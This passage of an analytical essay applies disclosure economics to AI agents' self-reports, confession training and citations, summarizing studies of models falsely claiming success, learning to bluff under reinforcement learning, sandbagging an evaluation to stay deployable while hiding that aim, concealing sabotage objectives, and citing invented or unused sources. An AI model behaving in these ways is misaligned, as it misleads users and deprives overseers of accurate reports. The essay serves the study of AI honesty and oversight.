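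An item can be authentic and still fail the relevance test. Suppose an agent claims that a login page locks users out after five wrong passwords, and quotes the clause of the specification that requires this. The quotation is accurate, but it shows only what the program should do. An agent that never wrote the lockout could quote the same clause, so the quotation has a likelihood ratio of 1 for this claim and also fails the availability test. Relevance still deserves its own test because the remedy is different. Checking the quotation against the original would not help the user, who needs the code or a test of the lockout.

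Completeness concerns what else the sender could have shown. Jiang observes that verifiability eliminates lies but can rarely exclude omissions. For example, a log of one successful run can be genuine while the sender leaves out failed runs. If a faulty program passes one run in five, an agent that runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass to show. A sound program that always passes is then only about 1.1 times as likely as the faulty one to yield such a log, compared with 5 times as likely if the agent runs each program once.

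An item can pass the completeness test if the user knows what the full set should contain. Investors who knew when the hedge fund's trading record began would notice missing returns, and a user who knows how many tests the agent ran would notice missing results. An agreed order can also reveal omissions. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a seller has time to prove only one of a product's attributes. In one equilibrium, the seller shows the first good attribute on the list, so a buyer who sees the fourth infers that the first three are bad. The seller has no reason to skip ahead, because showing a later attribute would make the buyer think worse of the product. Similarly, if an agent shows the first test it passed on an agreed list, the user could infer that it failed all the earlier ones.

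### Proving a fault and proving that there is none

One example can prove that a fault exists, but proving that none exists means covering every possible case. Suppose a faulty program gives wrong results on 1% of inputs and a sound program never does. A single wrong result proves the fault, but a correct result on a random input proves almost nothing, since a faulty program also produces one 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favor of soundness is only about 1.01. A hundred correct results in a row have a combined ratio of about 2.7, which raises a 50% belief that the program is sound to 73%. Raising it to 99% takes about 460 correct results.

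The same asymmetry applies to claims about conduct. One entry in a reliable log proves that an agent opened a file, but proving that it never did requires a complete record of its activity. Proving a negative is easier when there are few cases to check. If a program accepts only twelve inputs, for example, the agent can test them all.

This is a problem for voluntary disclosure, because an agent that wants a high estimate can easily prove the bad news it would rather withhold, but can't easily prove the good news it wants to share. Having speakers with conflicting preferences helps here too, since Lipman and Seppi found that a decision-maker then needs surprisingly little proof.

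Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with two lawyers arguing over damages. The first wants the judge to choose a high figure, and the second wants a low one. Only the second has evidence, and each item rules out just one wrong figure. The first lawyer names a figure, then the second may show one item and name a different figure. If the judge accepts the first lawyer's figure unless the second refutes it, the first does best by naming the true amount, because the second would refute any exaggeration but can't refute the truth.

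A second agent rewarded for finding faults would be a weaker check. The lawyers' example assumes that every false figure can be refuted, but a fault-finding agent may miss a fault. If it finds none, how much that supports the first agent's claim depends on how well it can find faults that exist.

### Disclosure and inspection

In disclosure, the sender chooses what evidence to show, whereas in inspection the receiver can take it without the sender's consent. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe inspection as reversing the property rights over evidence. Inspection usually takes some of the receiver's resources, because a receiver who could inspect without using any would always do so.

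The unraveling argument applies only to disclosure, because it depends on the agent's choice to stay silent. If the user could have opened the log at any time but never did, the user learns nothing about the agent from not having seen it.

The same kind of evidence can reach a user through disclosure or inspection. An agent discloses lines of a log when it selects them and pastes them into its report, while a user inspects the log by opening the complete version, saved by separate software. A readout can involve both, since an auditor inspects the model and then chooses whether to disclose the result.

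A receiver doesn't have to check every claim. Suppose several coding agents each submit a program and report its quality, and each tries to get the user to adopt its own. For problems like this, Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the best rule favors one agent chosen in advance. If no other agent reports a quality above a certain threshold, the user adopts the favored agent's program without checking it. Otherwise, the user checks the highest report and adopts that program if the report is true. If quality is spread evenly from 1 to 5 and each check reduces the user's benefit by half a point, the threshold is 3.

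This rule requires the user to commit to checking. Because the agents expect checks, they report honestly, so each check only confirms what the user was told and seems wasteful. But if the agents expect the user to skip the checks, they have reason to exaggerate again. Disclosure doesn't have this problem in the coding-agent example. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that when a sender always wants a higher estimate and the receiver's loss is the square of the error, the receiver gains nothing by committing in advance to how it will respond.

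## Whether an AI system behaves like the theory's sender

The theory's sender knows its type and chooses what to disclose so that the receiver will think well of it. A used-car seller plausibly fits this description. A language model may know little about its own behavior, and its reports may come from habits left by training.

### What models know about their own behavior

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether language models can predict their own behavior. They used nine behavioral evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Each evaluation covers many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then asked the model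 to predict that rate for each subject and calculated the correlation between predictions and measurements, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. They tested nine models from six labs, including three models that they tested both with and without reasoning.

| What the model received | Correlation when it predicted its own behavior | Correlation in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when it predicted what AI agents in general would do |
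| Its own measured behavior in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 when a different model read the same record |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 when it predicted what AI agents in general would do |

When models had only a description, they predicted better (+0.22) if they just had to say which of two situations would produce more of the behavior. But when models were given the exact questions, other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behavior better (+0.35) than the model's own predictions did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about such assistants, but no special knowledge of their own tendencies.

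The answers were also flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. On the capability evaluation, where a high rate reflects well on the model, naming the model raised the prediction. A sender that wants a high estimate would answer this way, but a habit of modest denial about harm would produce the same pattern. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

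If the coding agent's knowledge were this weak, it would have little to disclose. Quality, on the scale from 1 to 5, has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the agent's private information correlated at 0.22 with the quality of its work, revealing all of it would typically move the user's estimate by about 0.3 points. With a correlation of 0.04, the estimate would typically move by less than 0.1 points. Even if unraveling worked perfectly, the user's estimate would still be close to 3.

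That calculation is probably too pessimistic for finished work, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts of tendencies, whereas an agent that has just run a test can read the output. They suggest that a system able to look up its own behavioral record could describe itself accurately. But another model did at least as well with the same record, so a user with access to the record might do better to give it to a second model than to ask the first one about it.

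More capable models may not solve the problem. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate, although the study was too small to rule out a slight improvement. Fine-tuning (further training) a model on its own record taught it to predict the behavior in that record but also changed how it behaved, so its self-reports then partly described its earlier behavior.

### Mistaken reports

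An agent can also misjudge a single task because it doesn't know what counts as success. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had a language model play a text adventure in which the game software tracked whether the quest could be completed. The model could stop at any point and declare the quest complete, unreachable or incomplete. The game ended automatically when the quest was completed, so if the model stopped and declared it complete, it was always wrong.

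In one comparison, Bronder added a sentence explaining that only a particular move, which named the right place and its token, would complete the quest. On the same six solvable games, false verdicts fell from 18 of 59 plays to 0 of 58. Part of the drop came from the model giving fewer verdicts of any kind, in 10 plays instead of 43. But if each verdict had kept its earlier 42% chance of being false, the chance of getting ten with none false would have been about 0.4%. With the added sentence, the model also tried the winning move in 42 plays instead of 4, though it never won. These results come from one player model in one invented world, and Bronder doesn't claim that the size of the effect would carry over to other settings.

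The players who wrongly declared success may have disclosed everything they believed. They learned how the quest ended from one sentence, with no change in the reward, and a skeptical reader or a harsher penalty would not have given them that information. The theory's first premise, that the sender knows its type, fails here, and users who mistake this for concealment will look for the wrong remedy. Incentives can still matter indirectly, because a sender who expects doubt has more reason to check before reporting. A sender can also avoid learning bad news. *Covert learning and disclosure* is part of the literature on senders who choose what to find out as well as what to reveal.

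Some false reports come from the limited set of messages available. In Bronder's first series, the model could declare a quest only "complete" or "unreachable", and it made one of those two strong claims in 38 of 40 plays. After Bronder added "incomplete", strong claims on the same four games fell to 7 of 40, and 28 plays ended with the new verdict. The two series ran at different times, so something else may have contributed. "Incomplete" was also a safe choice because the game could never score it as false. Even so, a coding agent that can report only "pass" or "fail" may make false claims that a third option would have prevented.

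In a later series, a second model translated each player's prose into game moves. It sometimes recorded a final verdict of "complete" when the player had written that it was not stopping yet. Bronder found 8 such cases and 3 ambiguous ones among 256 verdicts. A user who saw only the recorded verdict would have blamed the player for the second model's mistake.

### How training can reward a bluff

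Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling its outputs, scoring them and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. If graders score "all done" above an honest account of a failure, the model will write "all done" more often. This doesn't require the model to have a goal, a plan or any belief about who will read the report. Such training can have the same effect on reports as a wish for a high estimate, and that effect is what the theory's fifth premise requires.

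*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when this happens in a case where one answer can be proved and the other can't. A model reads a computer program and says whether it is correct. If it says the program has a bug, it can give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm this. If it says the program is correct, tests cannot confirm the claim. The reward is *r* for a confirmed bug and *b* for any claim of correctness. On a buggy program, claiming correctness is a bluff that always earns *b*, while trying to prove the bug succeeds with probability *p* and earns *pr* on average. Honesty should therefore survive training if *pr*/*b* is greater than 1.

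The training algorithm, GRPO, compares eight answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose *p* is 0.7, *r* is 0.6, *b* is 0.5, and half of the eight answers are bluffs. The bluffs earn 0.5 each and the attempts earn 0.42 on average, so the group averages 0.46 and the model learns to bluff. If *r* rises to 1, the attempts average 0.7 and the model learns to attempt the proof.

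Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two code models, four variants of logic puzzles, and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as at most 20% honest answers. In six of the seven settings, they also found a ratio below 1 at which every run collapsed. In the mathematics setting, the answer with a sure reward was "I don't know", which earned 0 points. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost λ points, so "I don't know" has the higher expected score once λ exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a right answer. The model solved about 70% of the problems, so the threshold is a penalty of about 2.3. With a high enough penalty for errors, a model learns to say "I don't know" to problems it could solve.

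The collapsed models retained some distinction between true and false. On the easier logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart afterward. Like the theory's sender, these models held information that their reports did not convey. However, Bottman and Oblomkov had chosen the payoffs that made bluffing worthwhile.

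### When training works like a best response

Economists assume that a sender picks the best available message given how the receiver will respond. Bottman and Oblomkov's rule, which has exceptions, suggests that training can approximate this choice when the payoffs differ clearly and the model keeps producing both kinds of answer, so that the algorithm can compare them.

The first exception is that a model can get stuck bluffing even though honesty would have earned more with practice. Below a ratio of 1, training makes attempts rarer, but attempts that a checker grades also get better. Honesty recovers only if the success rate rises far enough before the model stops making attempts. To isolate this effect, the researchers ran a control in which the honest answer earned its reward at random, with the same average at the start. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checked models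 stayed honest and two were undecided, while all nine control models collapsed. A prediction based only on the initial payoffs would have been the same for both groups.

Training a model in one situation also changes its behavior in others. A correct program has no bug to prove, so a model that calls it buggy earns nothing, and a sender choosing its best response in each case would never do so. Yet when the researchers raised the ratio to 3, the two code models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time, down from 80% and 74%. The large reward for finding bugs in buggy programs had also made the models report bugs in correct ones.

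The theory's receiver also adjusts its beliefs to the sender's behavior, whereas the grader in this experiment was fixed. With a fixed grader, unraveling can stop partway. Suppose a developer trains the coding agent with a grader that scores a missing record as quality 3. Types 4 and 5 gain by attaching their records, types 1 and 2 gain by leaving theirs out, and disclosure spreads no further. If the developer then updates the grader to match the average quality of work without a record, the score for a missing record falls and type 3 also gains by disclosing. This suggests that each update corresponds to one round in the proof. A grader that scored missing records as 1 from the start would reach the proof's final outcome without any updates.

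The theory can help predict what a trained model will report if the training reward matched the payoffs in the analysis, the model tried the alternatives during training, and the situation resembles those it trained on. These conditions depend on how the model was trained, which is usually hard for users of the finished model to check.

### Confessions

If training creates the sender's incentives, a developer can also create an incentive to report bad news. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to produce a confession, a second output that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession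 for accuracy and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and can gain more by admitting it.

The reward model can make mistakes too, so why wouldn't a model that fools one grader fool the other? Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, answer with an example. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a false solution, so that cheating earns more. A false denial in the confession may also succeed 50% of the time, but an admission is easy to support because the model can show how it tricked the test. Honesty therefore earns more as long as the judge verifies honest confessions more than 50% of the time. This argument assumes that faults are easier to prove than their absence. The comparison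 is the same as Bottman and Oblomkov's, except that here the honest message is more likely to earn the reward.

OpenAI tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge. The tasks set exact word counts for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not contain twelve words, and the judge became worse at spotting violations during training. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly every violation. Barak and colleagues think the judge could recognize a miscount once the confession had pointed it out. A miscount is about as easy to confirm as any fault could be, so the result supports their argument only for faults that are easy to confirm.

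Across evaluations designed to provoke misbehavior, OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4%, where a false negative is a case in which the model breaks its instructions and then doesn't confess. Read literally, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it failed to confess to about one violation in five. A reader who saw a confession that reported no violation would then lower the probability of misbehavior from 20% to about 5%, assuming the model never confessed to faults it didn't have. OpenAI says that almost all the misses came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its error. A reward for honesty can't correct those misses, for the same reason that skepticism couldn't help the players in Bronder's game.

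Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to state that it had failed a specific objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The exception was an evaluation of sandbagging in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The share of full confessions appeared to fall in that evaluation. Most of the misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

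The model admitted its wrong answers, which a judge could confirm, but not its aim. The aim is what an investigator of sandbagging would want to know, but statements about aims are close to cheap talk. The example is only suggestive, because Barak and colleagues found the pattern by reading cases from a single evaluation.

In a related method, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make harmless factual errors and then admit them when questioned. The models also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even when instructed to conceal them. This is useful because developers can easily create factual errors for training but can't easily collect examples of every hidden objective.

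### Why confessions do not depend on unraveling

In the unraveling argument, the worst type has no reason to say anything, but confession training rewards it for identifying itself. The training doesn't depend on good types speaking first or on readers treating silence as bad news.

A numerical example shows how much the separate reward matters. Suppose the coding agent produces work of quality 1 but fools the grader into giving it 5 points. The agent earns 1 more point if the judge accepts its confession, which happens 90% of the time for an honest admission and 50% of the time for a false denial.

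| What happens to the main reward | Average total for admitting the fault | Average total for denying it |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 5 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| It drops to 1 whenever the judge concludes that the work is bad | 2.3 | 3.5 |

The agent does best by admitting the fault when the confession is rewarded separately, but by denying it when confessing can reduce the main reward. A developer who used confessions to find bad answers and then punished the model for those answers would bring back the motive to conceal them. The same could happen less directly if users gave poor ratings to agents that admitted failures and the developer trained later models on those ratings.

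Bottman and Oblomkov's results suggest that a large reward for admissions could also teach models to confess to things they didn't do. The confessions experiments show no clear sign of this, since models that behaved well mostly said so or didn't mention the bad behavior.

Confessions also cover only what the developer thought to ask about. A reasoning trace has no fixed list of topics, and Barak and colleagues regard traces and confessions as complementary. In a preliminary test of how well a monitor could detect influences on a model's answer, the monitor often did worse with the confession than with the trace, although the confession sometimes helped. In OpenAI's experiments, confessions still worked when the model produced no trace.

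### Objections and replies

In an online discussion of the January 2026 post, several readers questioned whether the argument extends beyond obvious cheating. One objected that the worrying cases are hard for a human to notice, such as tampering with a measurement. In such cases, a model could report whatever a human would conclude from the visible signals, and "this is fine" would be as hard to verify as the original work. Barak, Wu and colleagues concede that a model that could perfectly predict which statements the judge would accept might learn to make them. They argue that confessing is safer for a model that can't, especially if the judge has more computing power than the model.

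Another reader replied that training can tolerate random errors in the reward but not a consistent bias. Accurately imitating what the human judge would say earns a reward whenever telling the truth does, and also when the judge is mistaken. Training would therefore favor imitation, unless the habit of honesty formed first. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for confessions about work beyond the judge's understanding, and the word-count experiment doesn't address it.

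One objection supposes that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing subtle tampering that the confession leaves out, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as wrong. The model then does better to mention a few small faults and omit the tampering. Barak and colleagues reply that they are giving the judge more computing power and heavily penalizing confessions that leave out tampering or judgment calls. For disclosure to be the better choice on the objector's figures, the penalty would have to be more than 50 times the loss from a misunderstood confession. A better judge would help more, since it would change both probabilities.

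Other readers pointed out that a capable model may recognize when it is no longer in training and stop confessing. Barak and colleagues hope that honesty in confessions can become a reflex, like being trained to always write an exclamation mark after a certain word. They expect that such a model might try to get around the reflex by adding misleading material to its own context, and say that nobody yet knows how to prevent this. If honesty is a reflex, the model no longer weighs disclosure against concealment, and its confession is informative because its confessions have been reliable before, as with readings from an instrument.

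### Language models in disclosure games

The most direct test would make a language model the sender in Grossman and Milgrom's game, where it must tell the truth or stay silent, and see whether it discloses. A short search found no experiment that does this for a model reporting on its own work. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) cites both economists, but it uses language models to simulate human players.

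The closest experiments either allow lies or study something other than disclosure. *Truthful AI Advisors* collected 39,569 messages from models acting as senders, and all of them were cheap talk. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or deceive them. Even in the 79 games where it was honest, the others often doubted it, and agents that voiced doubt entered the deadly room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. An honest sender in that game cannot prove its warning, so it is in the same position as the type-5 agent that can only write "all done".

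*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models with private information follow equilibrium strategies. It reports 9,840 negotiations between models in which the buyer knew the state of demand and the seller didn't. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of cases but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, even though their instructions included the payoff formulas. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Bargaining differs from disclosure, but these results make it risky to assume that a model will find the equilibrium by reasoning about the game. A disclosure experiment could vary whether the sender has proof and how the receiver treats silence, then check whether the sender's choices change accordingly.

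### When the developer is the sender

A user's skepticism can cause disclosure only if it reaches someone who can respond. A finished model can respond within a conversation to information about the reader in its prompt, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same. If training has fixed how often the model attaches a log, the user's private suspicion won't change that. The suspicion may still affect the developer, through complaints or lost sales, and the developer can train the next version differently. The developer would then fit the theory's sender better than the model does, and unraveling would happen across product releases instead of messages. No source cited here models this process, so this argument is an inference from the economics.

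The developer chooses a reporting policy before knowing how each job will turn out. If it also pays to produce the records, it would choose never to disclose, like the earlier agent that could commit in advance. A developer whose agent does better work on average than its rivals' has a reason to disclose that average, but it can do so without showing users the records of individual jobs.

The developer can also choose how precise the reports are. Suppose the user accepts the coding agent's work only if its estimated quality is at least 3.5. With full disclosure, the user accepts only types 4 and 5, or 40% of the work. If the developer instead designs a log that shows only whether quality is at least 2, types 2 to 5 look the same to the user. Their average is exactly 3.5, so a user who accounts for this accepts them all, and acceptance rises to 80%. No reporting rule could raise it further,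 because including any type-1 work would bring the average below 3.5.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies when a sender can achieve this best outcome through voluntary disclosure, without committing to a rule in advance. The receiver must be willing to act as the sender hopes after each report, and no type may gain by revealing its exact quality. Both conditions hold here, because types 4 and 5 are accepted either way and types 2 and 3 would lose by revealing theirs. If a user treated "at least 2" as meaning 2, the arrangement would fail, and types 4 and 5 would need a more detailed log. The agent can't provide one if the developer has removed that option, however much the user doubts its report.

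The company that deploys a model can also be the sender. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the level of patience written into the agents' instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. A company could likewise instruct a coding agent to keep its summaries short and positive. A missing test result would then reflect the company's wishes, and the user could infer little about that job from the omission.

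## Citations and quotations

A citation points to something outside the AI system, so a reader can check it without trusting the system. But a reader may want to learn several things from a citation, and a check that answers one question may not answer the others.

### Four claims behind a citation

Suppose a research assistant answers a question and cites a report. The citation might support the claim that the report exists, that it says what the assistant attributes to it, that the answer is true, or that the assistant relied on the report to produce the answer. Only the last claim is about the assistant itself. The table shows how the tests of availability, relevance and completeness apply to each claim.

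| Claim | Could the assistant give the citation if the claim were false? | Does the citation bear on the claim? | What might be missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Yes, until someone looks it up | Yes | Nothing, since finding the source settles the matter |
| The source says what the assistant attributes to it | Yes, until someone compares the two | Yes, if the assistant identifies the passage | Nearby text that changes the meaning |
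| The answer is true | Yes, if the source is wrong | Only as far as the source is reliable | Sources that disagree |
| The assistant relied on the source | Yes, because it can pick a source after settling on an answer | Very little, since a source can agree with an answer that came from elsewhere | Other influences, including what the model learned in training |

### What a quotation check proves

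Software can easily check a quotation's wording by searching the source for the quoted words and rejecting the quotation if they aren't there. A quotation that passes is hard evidence that the source contains those words. Without the check, the quotation would be cheap talk, because a model could attribute any sentence to any document.

The software needs a copy of the source that the system can't change. A coding agent with permission to edit the specification could add a sentence to it and then quote that sentence accurately.

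Checking a quotation against its source proves only that the source contains those words. The quotation "the drug is safe" would pass even if the full sentence were "we found no evidence that the drug is safe". Requiring the model to quote whole sentences would prevent this, but it could still quote a sentence that is rejected later in the source.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind built at DeepMind. It answered questions using pages from Google Search and quoted a passage in support. After initial training, the model copied its quotations without error about 75% of the time. The researchers then made every quotation exact by allowing the model, once it began quoting, to produce only text from the retrieved page. Human raters judged 80% of its answers to one set of factual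 questions both plausible and supported by the quotation.

GopherCite's answers could be supported by a quotation and still be false. When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and accurately quoted a page about the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22.4% truthful, so at least 62% of the supported answers were not truthful.

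Menick and colleagues also point out that some true statements have no short quotation to support them. Few pages state that Red Bull doesn't give people wings, and proving that no US president was an AI researcher would mean listing every president's occupations. This breaks the unraveling argument's premise that the sender can prove every true claim. A reader who assumed the worst about every answer without a quotation would reject some good answers. A system that must always quote something may also do better with a false answer it can support with a quotation than with a true one it can't.

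### What recent audits found

Some citations point to sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work, and 3% to 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The systems probably made up the addresses with no record, though the archive is incomplete and some of the pages may once have existed. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate of apparently invented addresses, at 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's equivalent.

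Dead links are also the easiest failure to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

Models usually cite working, relevant pages, but those pages often don't support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports from the web and used a language model to judge the citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. These support rates may be somewhat too low. The study applied a citation at the end of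 a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which it may not have been meant to cover. It also counted a claim as unsupported whenever the judge was uncertain.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline.

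AI answers can become more accurate while their citations support them less often. At the request of the New York Times, the start-up Oumi used 4,326 searches to test AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the answers were correct with the Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google says the study has "serious holes", and Oumi used its own software to judge support.

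Developers have since replaced most of the models in these audits, so the results are a better guide to which failures to look for than to how common those failures are now.

### Correct and faithful citations

A citation can pass all these checks without showing where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the source supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the source is among the documents the model retrieved and causally influenced the statement.

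Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model receives two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model might take the answer from the first document and cite it, which would be faithful. It might instead produce the answer from its training, then cite the first document because it matches, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way. If the model only looked for the word "Berlin", it might cite the document about nightlife, and checking whether the cited document supports the answer would catch that mistake.

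Some systems always work this way, because they generate an answer first and search for sources afterward. GopherCite is a less clear case. It wrote each answer before the quotation, but the retrieved page was already in its prompt and could have influenced the answer. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quotation reflected the model's reason for its answer.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory when they have documents to use. They changed a fact, such as a date, everywhere it appeared in the documents and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, the answer must have come from memory. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable answers came from memory. In both models tested with date changes of different sizes, this share rose with the size of the change. For the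 larger model, it was 8.5% when the date changed by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when it changed by 120 to 200 years. Models may therefore rely on memory more when a document looks wrong, so the rates for unaltered documents could differ.

The models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a document about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the documents. For example, Llama-3.1-8B cited a document for 98% of the answers it took from documents and 94% of those it took from memory. The likelihood ratio is about 1.04, so a citation is almost no evidence of reliance and raises the probability that the answer came from the documents only from 84.1% to 84.6%.

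Checking whether the document supports the answer can't show which source the model used when the document and the model's memory agree. Abbas and colleagues found that software for such checks did no better than chance in their experiment. That result also reflects a weakness in the software, because the altered documents contradicted the remembered answers and a good checker would have detected the conflict. They had more success comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to an answer with and without the documents. Even so, at most 45% of the answers this method flagged came from memory. The method detected whether an answer was in the model's memory, but the model could still have taken that answer from the document.

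Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, copied internal activations between runs of Llama-3.1-8B with relevant and irrelevant documents. They found that the decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Amplifying the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct. These results come from one model and mostly from simple questions about single facts, but they suggest that a model can produce an answer and its citation through partly separate processes.

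### Whether rewarding correct answers helps

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by copying a few words from a model's answer into another document and checking whether the citation moved there. In Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents, the citation moved in up to 57% of cases. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on other models and added a control.

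In one case, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages. The model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an episode from a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

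The control measures how often a model would cite the passage without the added words. In the main version of the test this rate is zero, because the researchers chose passages that the model had not cited for that sentence. Another version used passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited 79% to 90% of these somewhere in its new answer after the researchers added the words, but it cited all of them without the words, so the high figures only reflected how the researchers had chosen the passages.

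Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, also rewarded some steps of the search. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to the altered passage in the main test.

| Question set | Instruction-tuned model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
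|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (other web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the instruction-tuned model's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits two of the three Wikipedia sets, but the rate for all three together is closer to one in eight. None of the agents was significantly better than the model it came from. R-Search had a higher rate of unfaithful citations on all four sets, although only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The likely explanation is that the agents' rewards never depended on which passage they cited, so a wrong citation carried no penalty.

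The experiment could have missed an improvement smaller than about 7 percentage points, which is half the rate on Natural Questions. The agents also had to use the passages they were given, whereas in training they had run their own searches.

A citation that moves can also be interpreted in more than one way. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage contains words from the answer, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The model may also have taken its answer from the article about Ledger and then chosen a citation by matching words. The one-in-seven figure therefore seems to me a better measure of how easily shared wording attracts a citation than of how often models answer from memory.

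Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing models during training when their citations follow the added words. This would discourage word matching, but a model could avoid the penalty and still answer from memory. A developer could also reward models for changing their answers when the facts in a document change, but this could teach them to repeat a document's false claims without objecting. The largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested objected in about a quarter of cases, giving both the altered fact and the one it remembered.

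### When correctness is enough

A reader who only wants the right answer may not care how the model found it. If a reliable source says that Berlin is the capital of Germany, anyone who opens it has good reason to believe the answer, even if the model added the citation after answering. People also often remember a fact first and look up a reference later. A correct citation is enough when the reader checks and understands the source, and the source is reliable and establishes the answer on its own.

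A reader who doesn't open the source has less evidence for judging the answer. The citation may still make the answer seem more trustworthy, but it gives the reader a reason to think the answer came from a source only if the system actually uses its sources.

Reliance also matters if the source may change. Suppose a company's assistant cites the current refund policy when answering customers, but its answers actually come from training. Its answers and citations will be correct until the company changes the policy, after which it may keep giving the old rule while citing the new document. An audit of correctness before the change would find no errors. Abbas and colleagues created much the same situation by altering their documents.

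A doctor who asks an assistant for a recommendation based on several conflicting trials may need to know which trials shaped it. If the assistant reached its conclusion first and then cited a trial that agrees with it, the citation doesn't provide that information.

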